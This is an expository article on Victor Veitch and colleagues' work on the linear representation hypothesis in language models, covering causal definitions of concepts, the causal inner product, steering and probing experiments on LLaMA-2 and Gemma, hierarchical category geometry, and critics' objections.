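# Victor Veitch on the linear representation hypothesis and the geometry of concepts in language models

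## Who is Victor Veitch, and what does he mean by a concept?

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent high-level concepts, such as the language of a text or the sex of the person it describes, as directions in their vector spaces. A language model turns text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. If the hypothesis is right, we can find out or change what the model is about to express with little more than linear algebra. The idea goes back to work on word vectors in the early 2010s, but the name became common much later. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Victor Veitch, a statistician at the University of Chicago, has spent several years trying to say precisely what the hypothesis means.

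Victor Veitch's University of Chicago page, last updated in July 2023, lists him as an assistant professor of statistics and data science and a research scientist at "Google Cambridge"; his X profile gives Google DeepMind. He worked on quantum computing before completing a doctorate in statistics at Toronto, and was then a postdoc at Columbia. His main field is causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if one thing were changed, rather than which things tend to occur together. He applied it to text before he began studying the internals of language models. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), which he co-wrote, studies how changing one part of a classifier's input affects its prediction. His main co-authors on the geometry of concepts are Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe, Yibo Jiang and Todd Nief. Park's doctoral dissertation, *The Geometry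 of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), collects three of the joint studies, on concepts with two values, on categories and hierarchies, and on steering.

### How a language model picks the next token

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. From the text so far, x, it computes a vector λ(x), the context embedding, which has d entries (d is 2,048 in one of Google's small Gemma models). The model also stores a vector of the same length for every token y that it could output. This unembedding vector, γ(y), stays the same whatever the text. LLaMA-2, the Meta model on which Veitch and his co-authors ran many of their experiments, has about 32,000 unembedding vectors.

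To score a candidate token, the model multiplies λ(x) and γ(y) entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the dot product λ(x)·γ(y). The softmax rule then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

Here P(y | x) is the probability that y comes next after x, and exp is the exponential function. The sum in the denominator runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one.

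Suppose "king" scores 5 and "queen" scores 3. Then "king" is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as "queen", no matter how the other tokens score. This ratio depends only on the gap between the two scores, which equals λ(x)·(γ("king") − γ("queen")), the dot product of the context embedding and the *difference* between the two words' unembedding vectors. Most of Veitch's theory relies on this fact. The formula also uses two vector spaces, one for contexts and one for output words, although people often talk as if there were one.

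### Three things that people call linear

In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a short talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Veitch (2023) called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom". He "quickly abandoned trying to decide whether or not it was true" and began asking what it meant, because researchers had been using the word "linear" for at least three different findings.

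The oldest is about parallel word differences. Subtract the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen", do the same with "man" and "woman", and the two differences point in roughly the same direction, which one can then take as the direction for sex. How well this works depends a good deal on the words one tries. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogy puzzles of this kind but fell below 30% on a larger collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set. (Veitch's group later took most of its own test concepts from that harder collection.)

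To train a linear probe, a researcher collects many context embeddings, labels each one by whether the output will be French or English, and fits a weighted sum of the entries of λ(x) that predicts the label. If the weighted sum tracks the log-odds of French well, the concept is "linear" in the sense that a very simple formula can compute it from the embedding.

A steering vector changes a model's output instead of predicting it. For example, adding a fixed vector to λ(x) switches the output from English to French, ideally without changing its other properties.

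These three notions are easy to confuse, and there is no obvious reason why they should go together. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024), the main paper of the series, gives the example of training data in which French text is disproportionately about men. A probe for French could rely partly on maleness and still predict well, because the two are correlated in the data. But adding the same probe vector to a context embedding may well make the text more male as well as more French. A probe's success shows that information can be read from the model, but not whether the model uses that information to produce its output, as Lee and colleagues stress. Park and colleagues went on to prove that suitable versions of all three notions fit together, but to state the theorems they first needed to define a concept.

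### A factor that one could change by itself

Veitch defines a concept as any factor of variation that can change in isolation and thereby affect the output. For example, one can translate a sentence from French to English while keeping its meaning, or make it about a woman without changing the language.

The formal definition comes from causal inference. A concept W is a latent, or unobserved, variable that is influenced by the context X and influences the output Y. For example, after "He is the", the male value of sex is far more probable than the female one, which makes "king" more likely than "queen". Park and colleagues consider only concepts with two values and give each an order, written male⇒female, with W = 0 for male and W = 1 for female. The order gives meaning to the plus or minus sign when concepts are represented as vectors.

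In the talk, Veitch said explicitly that concepts are distinctions that people can articulate and "don't need to have an ontological status for the model". The definition therefore doesn't imply that the model contains a component for sex or for French. I think this independence from the model is the definition's most useful feature, because it means the hypothesis could turn out false. One can pick a concept for reasons unrelated to vectors, then check whether the model has a direction for it.

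Changing the value of a concept W and nothing else gives a counterfactual pair of outputs, Y(0) and Y(1). For male⇒female, the pairs include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". Statisticians use the same notation for drug trials, where Y(1) is how a patient fares with the drug and Y(0) is how the same patient fares without it. A trial can observe only one of these for each patient, since nobody both takes the drug and goes without it, but with words one can write both down. This works only if the concept's value can be read from the output word alone, so that "king" always means W = 0, an assumption that Park and colleagues state explicitly.

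With two concepts there are four combinations to fill in. Let Z be English⇒French:

| | English (Z = 0) | French (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| male (W = 0) | king | roi |
| female (W = 1) | queen | reine |

Every cell contains a word, so sex and language can vary independently. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. A similar table for English⇒French and English⇒Russian would have an English word ("king"), a French word and a Russian word, but the last cell would need a word that had changed from English to both French and Russian. No such word exists, so these two concepts are not causally separable.

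Separable concepts can still be correlated. If most French text were about men, sex and language would be correlated in the data, but all four words would still be available and one could change either concept without changing the other.

### Where the definition came from

The definition began in work on image generators. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), with Veitch as senior co-author, asked how models such as Stable Diffusion combine ideas that seldom occur together. Their latent variable contains whatever about an image matters to a person writing its caption, such as whether it shows a mathematician, but not whether pixel 14 is red. They treated a prompt as a set of probabilities over concepts. They edited the model's score, a vector that gives roughly the direction in which to nudge the pixels to make the picture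 more probable given the prompt. They replaced the part of the score belonging to one concept, such as style, and left the rest alone. Ten raters compared the results on 49 unlikely pairings of subject and style, such as a nuclear power plant as a Baroque painting. They preferred the edited images 47.6% of the time and images from an ordinary prompt 16.2% of the time, and found all the options bad in 19.8% of cases.

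Causal separability also appears in that paper, in a stricter form. An image must split into a part that depends on one concept, a part that depends on the other, and a remainder. Sex and species fail this test when the species are deer and humans, because male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of the picture shows sex independently of species. The editing method also failed on this example. Sex and species do meet the later definition for language, because "man", "woman", "stag" and "doe" cover all four combinations. That definition is weaker. The image version implies that concepts occupy their own subspaces, while the language version guarantees only that the combinations exist, so one still has to check whether "stag" and "doe" differ in the same direction as "man" and "woman".

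### Truthfulness and sycophancy

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post that mainly criticizes the geometry in the later work on hierarchies, objects that the method handles only concepts that a pair of single tokens, such as "king" and "queen", can tell apart. On this view, it is unclear how one would define the concepts people worry about, such as truthfulness or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

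The post also points out that "king" and "queen" differ in more than sex. One starts with k and the other with q, and they are neighbouring cards in a deck. This objection is easier to answer than the first, because a concept corresponds to a whole set of pairs, including some, like "man" and "woman", that have nothing to do with cards. Averaging over many pairs should cancel most incidental differences, but not one that all the pairs share.

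The assumption that one can identify a concept from the output alone fails for truthfulness, because a word has no truth value by itself. "Sydney" is true after "The largest city in Australia is" and false after "The capital of Australia is". Similarly, "yes" may be flattery or an honest answer, depending on the question.

A defender can reply that Veitch's underlying definition of a concept is broader than the added assumption about words. His talk describes a concept either as a latent variable between prompt and output or as a set of counterfactual pairs, and the first description does not involve single words. His 2021 paper treats the sentiment of a whole product review as something one can intervene on, by changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!". *RATE* (2024), also from his group, estimates the causal effect of a text's attributes on the scores of reward models, the models that grade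 replies during training. By the same logic, a flattering reply and a frank one to the same question could form a counterfactual pair for sycophancy.

This seems right as a defence of the definition, but it doesn't show that the geometry works for longer text. Only single tokens have an unembedding vector γ(y), so the difference γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) is undefined when Y(1) and Y(0) are paragraphs. It is also hard to change only a reply's frankness, since the content changes too, and probably the tone and length.

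Theories with explicit latent variables avoid only part of this problem. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiang, Rajendran, Veitch and colleagues describe language by a long list of yes-or-no concepts, such as positive versus negative sentiment. The context determines some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not sex. Yet for simplicity they too assume that the next token reveals the value of every concept. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), by another group, assumes that latent concepts generate both the context and the next token, and derives an approximately linear relation between the model's representations and the log-probabilities of those concepts given the context. Because that result concerns the latent variables themselves, it suggests that this kind of theory need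 not start from word pairs.

The experiments on language models have used concepts closely tied to individual words. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in 2024, including verb endings, plurals, capital cities and translations, all with words that are single tokens in LLaMA-2. The follow-up by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, doesn't require a concept to have a natural opposite, so "is an animal" can count as one. It covers more than 900 concepts, but builds them from the word lists of WordNet, a lexical database. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) mentions truthfulness in its opening paragraph and allows any linear probe as a starting point, but its account of what steering should leave unchanged still sorts the vocabulary into pairs like "father" and "mother".

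Other researchers report finding directions of the kind the critics ask about. According to Lee and colleagues, Agarwal, Navani and Barez (2025) probed and steered for traits including truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, and had the most success at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. That is well before the final layer, where the softmax formula and Veitch's definitions of a linear representation apply.

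## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction?

A language model represents contexts and output words in separate vector spaces, so a concept such as sex could be a direction in either. Park and colleagues (2024) defined both directions. They proved that the word-space direction works as a probe and the context-space direction works as a steering vector, then looked for a way to compute the steering vector from the probe.

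### A direction for words and a direction for contexts

Counterfactual pairs define a concept's direction in word space. A vector γ̄_W is the *unembedding representation* of a concept W if, for every pair, the difference γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) is a positive multiple of γ̄_W. For gender, "queen" minus "king" may be longer than "woman" minus "man", but both must point in the same direction.

Now suppose the next word is certain to be either "king" or "queen". The first theorem gives the log-odds that it is "queen":

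logit P(Y = Y(1) | Y is Y(0) or Y(1), λ) = α λ·γ̄_W

Here α is a positive number that can differ from pair to pair. The result follows because the log-odds equal λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")), and that difference is by definition a multiple of γ̄_W. So the word-pair direction is a linear probe that requires no training.

Unlike a trained probe for French, the word-pair direction cannot pick up maleness from French contexts that are mostly about men, because it uses no contexts. "Roi" minus "king" compares two male words and "reine" minus "queen" compares two female ones, so sex cancels even if French text mentions one sex far more often. However, the theorem covers only the choice within a pair, not the probability that the next word belongs to the pair. Lee and colleagues add that it does not cover ordinary probing, in which researchers learn both the direction and a threshold from labelled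 examples.

The context-space direction is defined using pairs of prompts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second prompt makes a female word more likely to come next. Ideally it changes nothing else, so once we fix the sex of the next word, every causally separable concept has the same probabilities after both prompts. A vector λ̄_W is the *embedding representation* of W if, for every such pair, the second context embedding minus the first is a positive multiple of λ̄_W.

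The second theorem says that λ̄_W steers. Adding more and more of it to any context embedding keeps raising the odds of "queen" against "king", while the odds of "roi" against "king" stay put. Two conditions do the work:

λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0, and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0 for every concept Z causally separable from W

A steering vector for sex must therefore be perpendicular to the *word* directions of the other concepts, but it need not be parallel to the word direction for sex. This is easy to miss because both are lists of d numbers.

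### Four words in two dimensions

A toy model with four words and two-dimensional vectors shows the difference. Let king = (0, 0), queen = (1, 0), roi = (1, 1) and reine = (2, 1). Both male–female pairs differ by (1, 0) and both English–French pairs by (1, 1), so each concept has an exact direction in word space. The two directions are 45 degrees apart.

Start from the context embedding λ = (0, 0), which gives every word a score of zero and a probability of 0.25. Then try two ways of making the output more female:

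| Added to λ | king | queen | roi | reine | Female share | French share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (1, −1) | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Adding the word direction (1, 0) makes the output more female, but also more French by the same amount. Adding (1, −1) instead changes the sex odds by the same amount without changing the language odds, because it is perpendicular to (1, 1), the word direction for language.

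With four words we can find (1, −1) by inspection. In a real model we could try to find it from pairs of prompts, but two prompts that differ in exactly one respect are hard to write. Word pairs are much easier to find, so Park and colleagues wanted a rule that turns (1, 0) into (1, −1).

### Why training leaves the angles open

An obvious idea is to choose coordinates in which separable concepts are at right angles, so that one vector can serve both purposes. The model's own coordinates have no special claim here. Take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β, and replace

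γ by Aγ + β, and λ by A⁻ᵀλ

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. Every score λ·γ then changes by the same amount for all tokens, and softmax ignores a shared change. The new model gives every word the same probability as the old one after every text. Next-token training scores a model only on those probabilities, so its objective has no reason to prefer either version.

Angles do change, though. In the toy model, let A have the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The four words move to (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the corners of a square, and the angle between sex and language increases from 45 to 90 degrees. The cosine similarity of the two concepts is therefore 0.71 in the original model and 0 in the transformed one, although both models give the same output probabilities for every text.

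Parallel lines stay parallel after the change, since A maps parallel differences to parallel differences. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to a much more general setting. It shows that models with identical next-token probabilities are related by linear maps between suitable subspaces, even when their vectors have different dimensions. Under certain conditions, a linear property such as "easy"–"easiest" being parallel to "lucky"–"luckiest" holds either in all of these models or in none. So it makes sense to ask whether a language model has a direction for a concept, but whether two such directions are perpendicular also depends on the choice of geometry.

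### The causal inner product

An inner product takes two vectors and returns a number, and it determines which vectors are perpendicular. The ordinary dot product (the Euclidean inner product) is one example. Others have the form u·Mv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Park and colleagues call an inner product *causal* if the vectors for any two causally separable concepts W and Z are perpendicular under it, meaning γ̄_W·Mγ̄_Z = 0.

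Their unification theorem says that M then converts the word direction into the steering direction:

λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W (up to length)

Mγ̄_W meets the two conditions for a steering vector. Its dot product with γ̄_Z is zero because the inner product is causal, and its dot product with γ̄_W is positive because it is the squared length of γ̄_W under that inner product. These conditions single out one direction only if there are d − 1 other concepts, each separable from W, whose directions together with γ̄_W span the whole space. LLaMA-2 has d = 4,096, so this would take 4,095 other concepts, and nobody has a list of them.

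That also rules out finding M by collecting concepts one at a time. Park and colleagues instead estimate it from the vocabulary, on the assumption that a random word's value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on a separable one. If we draw a token at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Drawing from the vocabulary matters, because in running text the two could easily be correlated. The assumption leads to

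M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

where Cov(γ), the covariance matrix, records how much the entries of the unembedding vectors vary and how far they vary together. Using this M amounts to whitening the vectors first and then taking ordinary dot products.

In the toy model, Cov(γ)⁻¹ has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying it by the language direction (1, 1) gives (0, 4), which is perpendicular to (1, 0), so sex and language are now at right angles. Multiplying it by the sex direction (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which is four times the vector (1, −1) that changed sex without changing language.

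The example works because the vocabulary fills every cell of the two-by-two table exactly once. Without "reine", the same formula puts sex and language 60 degrees apart, and its steering vector for sex also pushes the output towards French. Real vocabularies have such gaps. "Princess", for instance, is two tokens in LLaMA-2, so it has no unembedding vector of its own. One missing word hardly matters among 32,000 tokens, but a systematic gap could affect the result.

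A second weakness is that making separable concepts perpendicular doesn't determine how long each concept's direction should be. This leaves d free numbers, the diagonal entries of a matrix D. Park and colleagues set D to the identity matrix and say they have no principle for doing so. This choice is practical because M then depends only on the vocabulary, so one can compute it without knowing any concepts. For the d concepts that the theorem starts from, the choice of D changes only the length of the steering vectors, but for mixtures of those concepts it can also change the direction. In the square version of the toy model, the direction from "king" to "reine" is 45 degrees from the direction from "king" to "queen". If we make the language side three times as long, the angle becomes about 72 degrees, while sex and language remain perpendicular.

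### The tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a small open model from 2023. Of their 27 concepts, 22 came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, four were language pairs and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. Male⇒female had 11 word pairs, while the other concepts had between 4, for pronouns and their possessives, and 63, for plurals.

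For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the held-out pair pointed along it. They did the same with 100,000 random word pairs as a baseline. The real pairs lined up clearly better than the random ones for every concept except thing⇒part, which has pairs such as "bus" and "seats". This exception makes some sense, because a bus and its seats don't obviously differ in the same way as other things and their parts. The result is good evidence that the other concepts have approximate directions in word space, though the definition requires exactly parallel differences and the real ones were noisy. Some of the noise comes from tokenization. For example, the French word "est" (east) is also a fragment of "estuary" and "estrange".

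Under the estimated causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different verb endings. (Later work on hierarchies led to a dispute over whether whitening would make almost any set of vectors look perpendicular.) Most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were also nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, which the theory gives no reason to expect. But the ordinary dot product made common⇒rare overlap with many unrelated concepts, and it did not show the link between English⇒French and French⇒Spanish. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, it failed to capture meaning, while the causal inner product still worked. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures (2025)* offers some later support. Its experiments used sparse autoencoders, networks that break vectors into a few interpretable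 parts, and found no meaningful features in the unembedding matrix without whitening.

To test the probe theorem, Park and colleagues applied the French⇒Spanish direction, built only from word pairs like "année" and "año", to 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia. It separated the two languages, while the male⇒female direction did not. This is probably the most convincing of the experiments, because the direction came from isolated words and the test used real text.

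The steering test used 15 prompts, written by ChatGPT-4, that LLaMA-2 was most likely to continue with "king". Adding the male⇒female steering vector, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" almost unchanged. After "Long live the", the most likely word changed from "king" to "Queen" and then, with stronger steering, to "queen", and "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the strongest steering made "woman" the most likely word and "queen" the second, so the output became female but was no longer entirely royal. The test used only prompts that lead to "king" and compared words only within pairs. In their 2026 paper, Park and colleagues object that these logit differences are not probabilities.

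Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) got a less favorable result in *Concepts Whisper*, which tested whether whitening helps to carry concept directions from one language to another, using the same 27 concepts, 17 models and four language pairs. As a control, they stretched the space by the same amounts as whitening does, but along random axes. Alignment was better with real whitening than with none 50.3% of the time, and better with the random version than with none 51.0% of the time. Using the axes that were supposed to carry the meaning therefore made no measurable difference. This counts against one hoped-for use of the causal inner product, but not against the theorems, which don't cover moving directions between languages.

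A second finding from the same study fits the theory better. Acharya and colleagues found that differences between unembedding vectors lie mostly along axes where the vocabulary varies a lot, while concept directions taken from the model's final-layer activations lean towards axes where it varies little. In 13 of the 17 models, the concept directions leaned this way more than random directions did. Multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ would produce this difference, because it shrinks the high-variance parts of a vector and stretches the rest. In the toy model, the axis of greatest variance accounts for 72% of the squared length of the word direction for sex, but only 5% for the steering vector. The study's evidence is only suggestive, because its activations came from the model processing the words, not from contexts in which it was about to produce them.

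### Why would training produce directions at all?

The theorems show what follows if a concept has a direction, but they don't explain why it should have one. Jiang and colleagues give two explanations, both based on their model of language as a list of yes-or-no concepts.

Suppose that whenever the context leaves sex open, the odds of male versus female don't depend on the other concepts. A model that learns these odds correctly must give "king" and "queen" the same difference in score as "man" and "woman" in every such context. The vector difference between "king" and "queen" is then parallel to the one between "man" and "woman", at least within the space that those contexts span. This holds if all the concepts are independent, which is a strong assumption about real language.

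The other explanation is about how the model learns. When the context shows that the next word is female, "king" should have probability zero. Softmax can never output zero, so training keeps pushing the scores of "king" and "queen" further apart. In a simplified version of this problem, gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors) turns the difference between the two word vectors in every pair towards the same direction. If the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the context differences turn towards it as well. Gradient descent can thus favor some coordinate systems even though the training objective does not, which would help explain why the ordinary dot product works fairly well in LLaMA-2.

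In simulations with three to seven concepts, the learned differences were almost parallel, with average cosine similarities of 0.97 or higher. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with the matching word directions than with unrelated ones, but much less closely than in the simulations. The mechanism seems plausible for real models, but the proof covers only an isolated part of the training problem.

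### One hypothesis or several?

All of these theorems concern the final layer, but Lee and colleagues point out that the clearest linear structure tends to appear in the middle layers, and why it does is still an open problem. They also show that the three notions of linearity seem to fit together at any layer if the same vector v is used as both probe and steering vector, because adding αv to an embedding raises its probe score by α times the squared length of v. This guarantees only that the target concept increases. In the toy model, adding (1, 0) raises the probe score but also makes the output more French.

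Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that each claim should specify the changes of coordinates under which it is meant to hold. A feature may be a displacement added to an activation, a linear function that reads something from it (a probe), one of many directions that sum to it, or a subspace of several dimensions. When the activations change by A, a displacement v becomes Av, while a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for turning probes into displacements respects all such changes, except the trivial rule that turns every probe into zero, so one has to choose an inner product. They credit Park and colleagues with stating their choice openly, which lets critics debate whether it is the right one.

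When a model has more features than dimensions, making them readable by linear probes can also take more neurons than storing them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider a layer that represents m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. If the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, about k log(m/k) neurons are enough when any decoding method is allowed, but the number grows roughly with k² when linear probes must recover every feature. So the claim that a model's features are linearly readable is stronger than the claim that they add up linearly. The probe for "cat" must be nearly perpendicular to the direction that represents "happy", but the directions that represent "cat" and "happy" may overlap, much as those for sex and language do in the toy model.

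Some recent work builds on the causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models (2026)*, for example, uses it to put contexts and words in the same space. The paper's definition of an attribute's direction includes the requirement that moving along that direction leaves other attributes unchanged.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. The strong version, that networks represent *all* features as directions, already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that *some* features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues would rather researchers name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset, and say whether they mean that the feature can be read from the representation or that the model uses it to produce its output. The choice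 of feature alone can change the result. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99%.

The 2024 steering result concerns how the model uses a direction. On 15 prompts that lead to "king", adding one vector in the final layer of LLaMA-2 7B changes the odds of "queen" relative to "king" but barely affects the odds of "King" relative to "king".

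## How are categories and hierarchies arranged, and does the arrangement reflect meaning?

The 2024 theory relies on pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Such pairs cannot define a concept like "is an animal", because "dog" has no counterpart that is the same in every respect except for not being an animal. In their follow-up study, Park et al. used sets of words instead. The category *animal* consists of all the tokens that name animals, such as "dog", "eagle" and "trout". *Mammal* is subordinate to *animal* because every word in the *mammal* set is also in the *animal* set.

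From this starting point, Veitch and his coauthors derived simple geometric shapes for categories and hierarchies. The evidence for these shapes is disputed because some of it looks the same for made-up categories.

### How a direction gets a length

The concept directions of the 2024 theory have no particular length, because a steering vector still steers if we double it. But we need to know each vector's length to subtract *animal* from *mammal*. Theorem 4 of the follow-up provides a length.

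Steering towards *animal* should not change which animal the model prefers. Let u be a steering vector of length 1 for *animal*, and let g(y) be the unembedding vector of the token y after whitening. Adding u to the context embedding (in matching coordinates) changes the log-odds of "dog" against "eagle" by u·(g("dog") − g("eagle")). This change has to be zero, so "dog" and "eagle" must have the same dot product with u. The same goes for any other two animal words, and for any two words outside the category, such as "car" and "flower". That leaves only two possible values, and we can choose the origin so that the lower one is zero:

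u·g(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 otherwise

Park et al. represent *animal* by a vector, ℓ_animal, that points along u and has length b, a positive number. In this ideal case, "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". Park et al. expect training to produce only an approximation of this, with animal words scattered around b and a spread that is small compared with b.

### Triangles and right angles

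Park et al. represent a category by the shape whose corners are the vectors of its values. The chosen shape for {mammal, bird, fish} is a triangle, and larger categories are represented by the corresponding polytope, a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. The definition also covers lists of unrelated items, such as {dog, sandwich, running}.

Natural categories should have a simpler shape. If the model can give a category's values any mix of probabilities, the vectors for those values are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line instead, moving along it could not make fish more likely without also changing the odds of mammal against bird.

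The main result, Theorem 8, is about hierarchies: ℓ_animal is perpendicular to ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal. By Theorem 4, ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal has the same dot product with every mammal word and a lower one with every other animal word, so adding it to a context embedding makes mammals more likely relative to other animals. Steering towards *animal* must not change that relative probability, so the two vectors must be perpendicular under the causal inner product.

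The vector for *mammal* is the vector for *animal* plus a perpendicular part that is specific to mammals. Similarly, ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal is perpendicular to ℓ_animal, and each step down a chain of categories is perpendicular to the step before. Park et al. suggest using sparse autoencoders to find these perpendicular parts, since the full vectors for *animal*, *mammal* and *bird* overlap and may be hard to disentangle.

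### The tests on WordNet

WordNet arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories. Park et al. kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions. They estimated each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis that looks for a direction along which the category's words have a high average value and little spread.

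They first estimated each vector from 70% of the category's words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for everything else, and the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words' scores fell to about 0. This is good evidence that the words in a typical WordNet category share something that a single direction can pick out.

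The parent's vector and the child-minus-parent vector were also nearly at right angles, with a cosine close to 0 across the noun and verb hierarchies. The noun results looked similar in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta.

The steering test added the vector for a contrast between two parent categories and measured how the logit differences between pairs of words changed. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all pairs.

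| Vector added | Change in its own word pairs | Change in pairs from a lower-level contrast |
|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well, but the odds for individual pairs change, when under the theory none should. A change of 1.22 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of a particular reptile against a particular mammal by about 3.4. The average change is near zero because increases for some pairs cancel decreases for others.

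The test also involves no text. Adding a vector changes a logit difference by the same amount after every context, so one can calculate the whole table from the word vectors. Park et al. estimated these vectors from the full word lists, so they fitted and tested them on the same words.

### Would nonsense categories look the same?

Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and their co-authors argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (December 2024, and an ICLR blog post in 2025) that the right angles and polytopes are trivial. They reran the original code on five nonsense categories of around 100 words each, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots looked much like those for animals, with the same right angles and simplices. Plots of the real animal categories also looked much the same when they replaced Gemma's unembedding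 vectors with random ones.

The simplices are the easiest part to explain. Any three points not on a line form a triangle, and any four not in a plane form a tetrahedron. A handful of points in 2,048 dimensions will almost never line up by accident, so they will almost always form a simplex, and we learn very little from finding one.

For the right angles, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives an example with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular. The critics declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is a special kind of blegg called a "lant". They write the parent's vector as a + b + c, which is too long: its product with child minus parent is 1 − 3 = −2. With the length that Theorem 4 requires, the parent is (a + b + c)/3, and the argument works:

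parent·(child − parent) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

This calculation doesn't use the tokens' meanings, so it gives zero for any hierarchy we invent. In a real model, the word vectors cannot all be perpendicular because the vocabulary is far larger than the number of dimensions. But the cosine between two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions is typically only about 0.02, so the critics expect the result to hold approximately.

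Fitting makes the problem worse. With 100 words and 2,048 dimensions, there is almost always a direction along which all 100 words have exactly the same value, whatever the words are, so a plot of the words used in the fit will make any list look like a category. A reader who commented on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* pointed out that the mammals in the original plot of *animal* against *mammal* had helped to determine both axes. They were therefore bound to score high on both, and the same was true of the nonsense version. The plots are weak evidence for the theory, but the nonsense plots don't show that real categories are no different from invented ones. To find out whether they differ, we need tests on words that the fit did not use, or comparisons that chance cannot reproduce.

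### How good are the controls?

The final version of the study includes several controls, which may have been added before the critics raised their objections. Park et al. posted the first version in June 2024, and its main text has neither shuffled vectors nor random parents. The final version, from February 2025, has both. However, Park et al. also posted a revision in October 2024, two months before the LessWrong post. The post already calls the result on right angles Theorem 8, as the final version does, although it was Theorem 6 in June.

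One control replaces each category's parent with a random category. The cosine is then far from 0, which Park et al. take as a sign that the right angles are not just a byproduct of high dimensions. The control doesn't rule this out, because it would give the same result if nearly all vectors were perpendicular. For example, if a category's vector v and the random parent's vector r are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between v − r and r is −1/√2, or about −0.71.

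Shuffling the word vectors is a better test. The right angles remained, which at first supported the critics. Park et al. concede in an appendix that set inclusion can produce right angles. Their example is a "parent" made up of "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond", with the first three as its "child". If each category's vector is roughly the mean of its words' vectors, the right angle requires only that the child's words score as high on the parent's vector, on average, as all the parent's words do. An arbitrary subset will roughly meet this condition.

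Park et al. therefore drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that a child's words were no longer all in its parent's sample. The cosines for the real vectors stayed near 0, while those for the shuffled vectors fell to about −0.2. They call a cosine of −0.2 "highly nontrivial" in so many dimensions. Yet the sampling alone can account for it, because the parent's vector fits its own sample better than it fits the child's. If all word vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and each category's vector is the mean of its own sample, the cosine is about −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 when it has three times as many.

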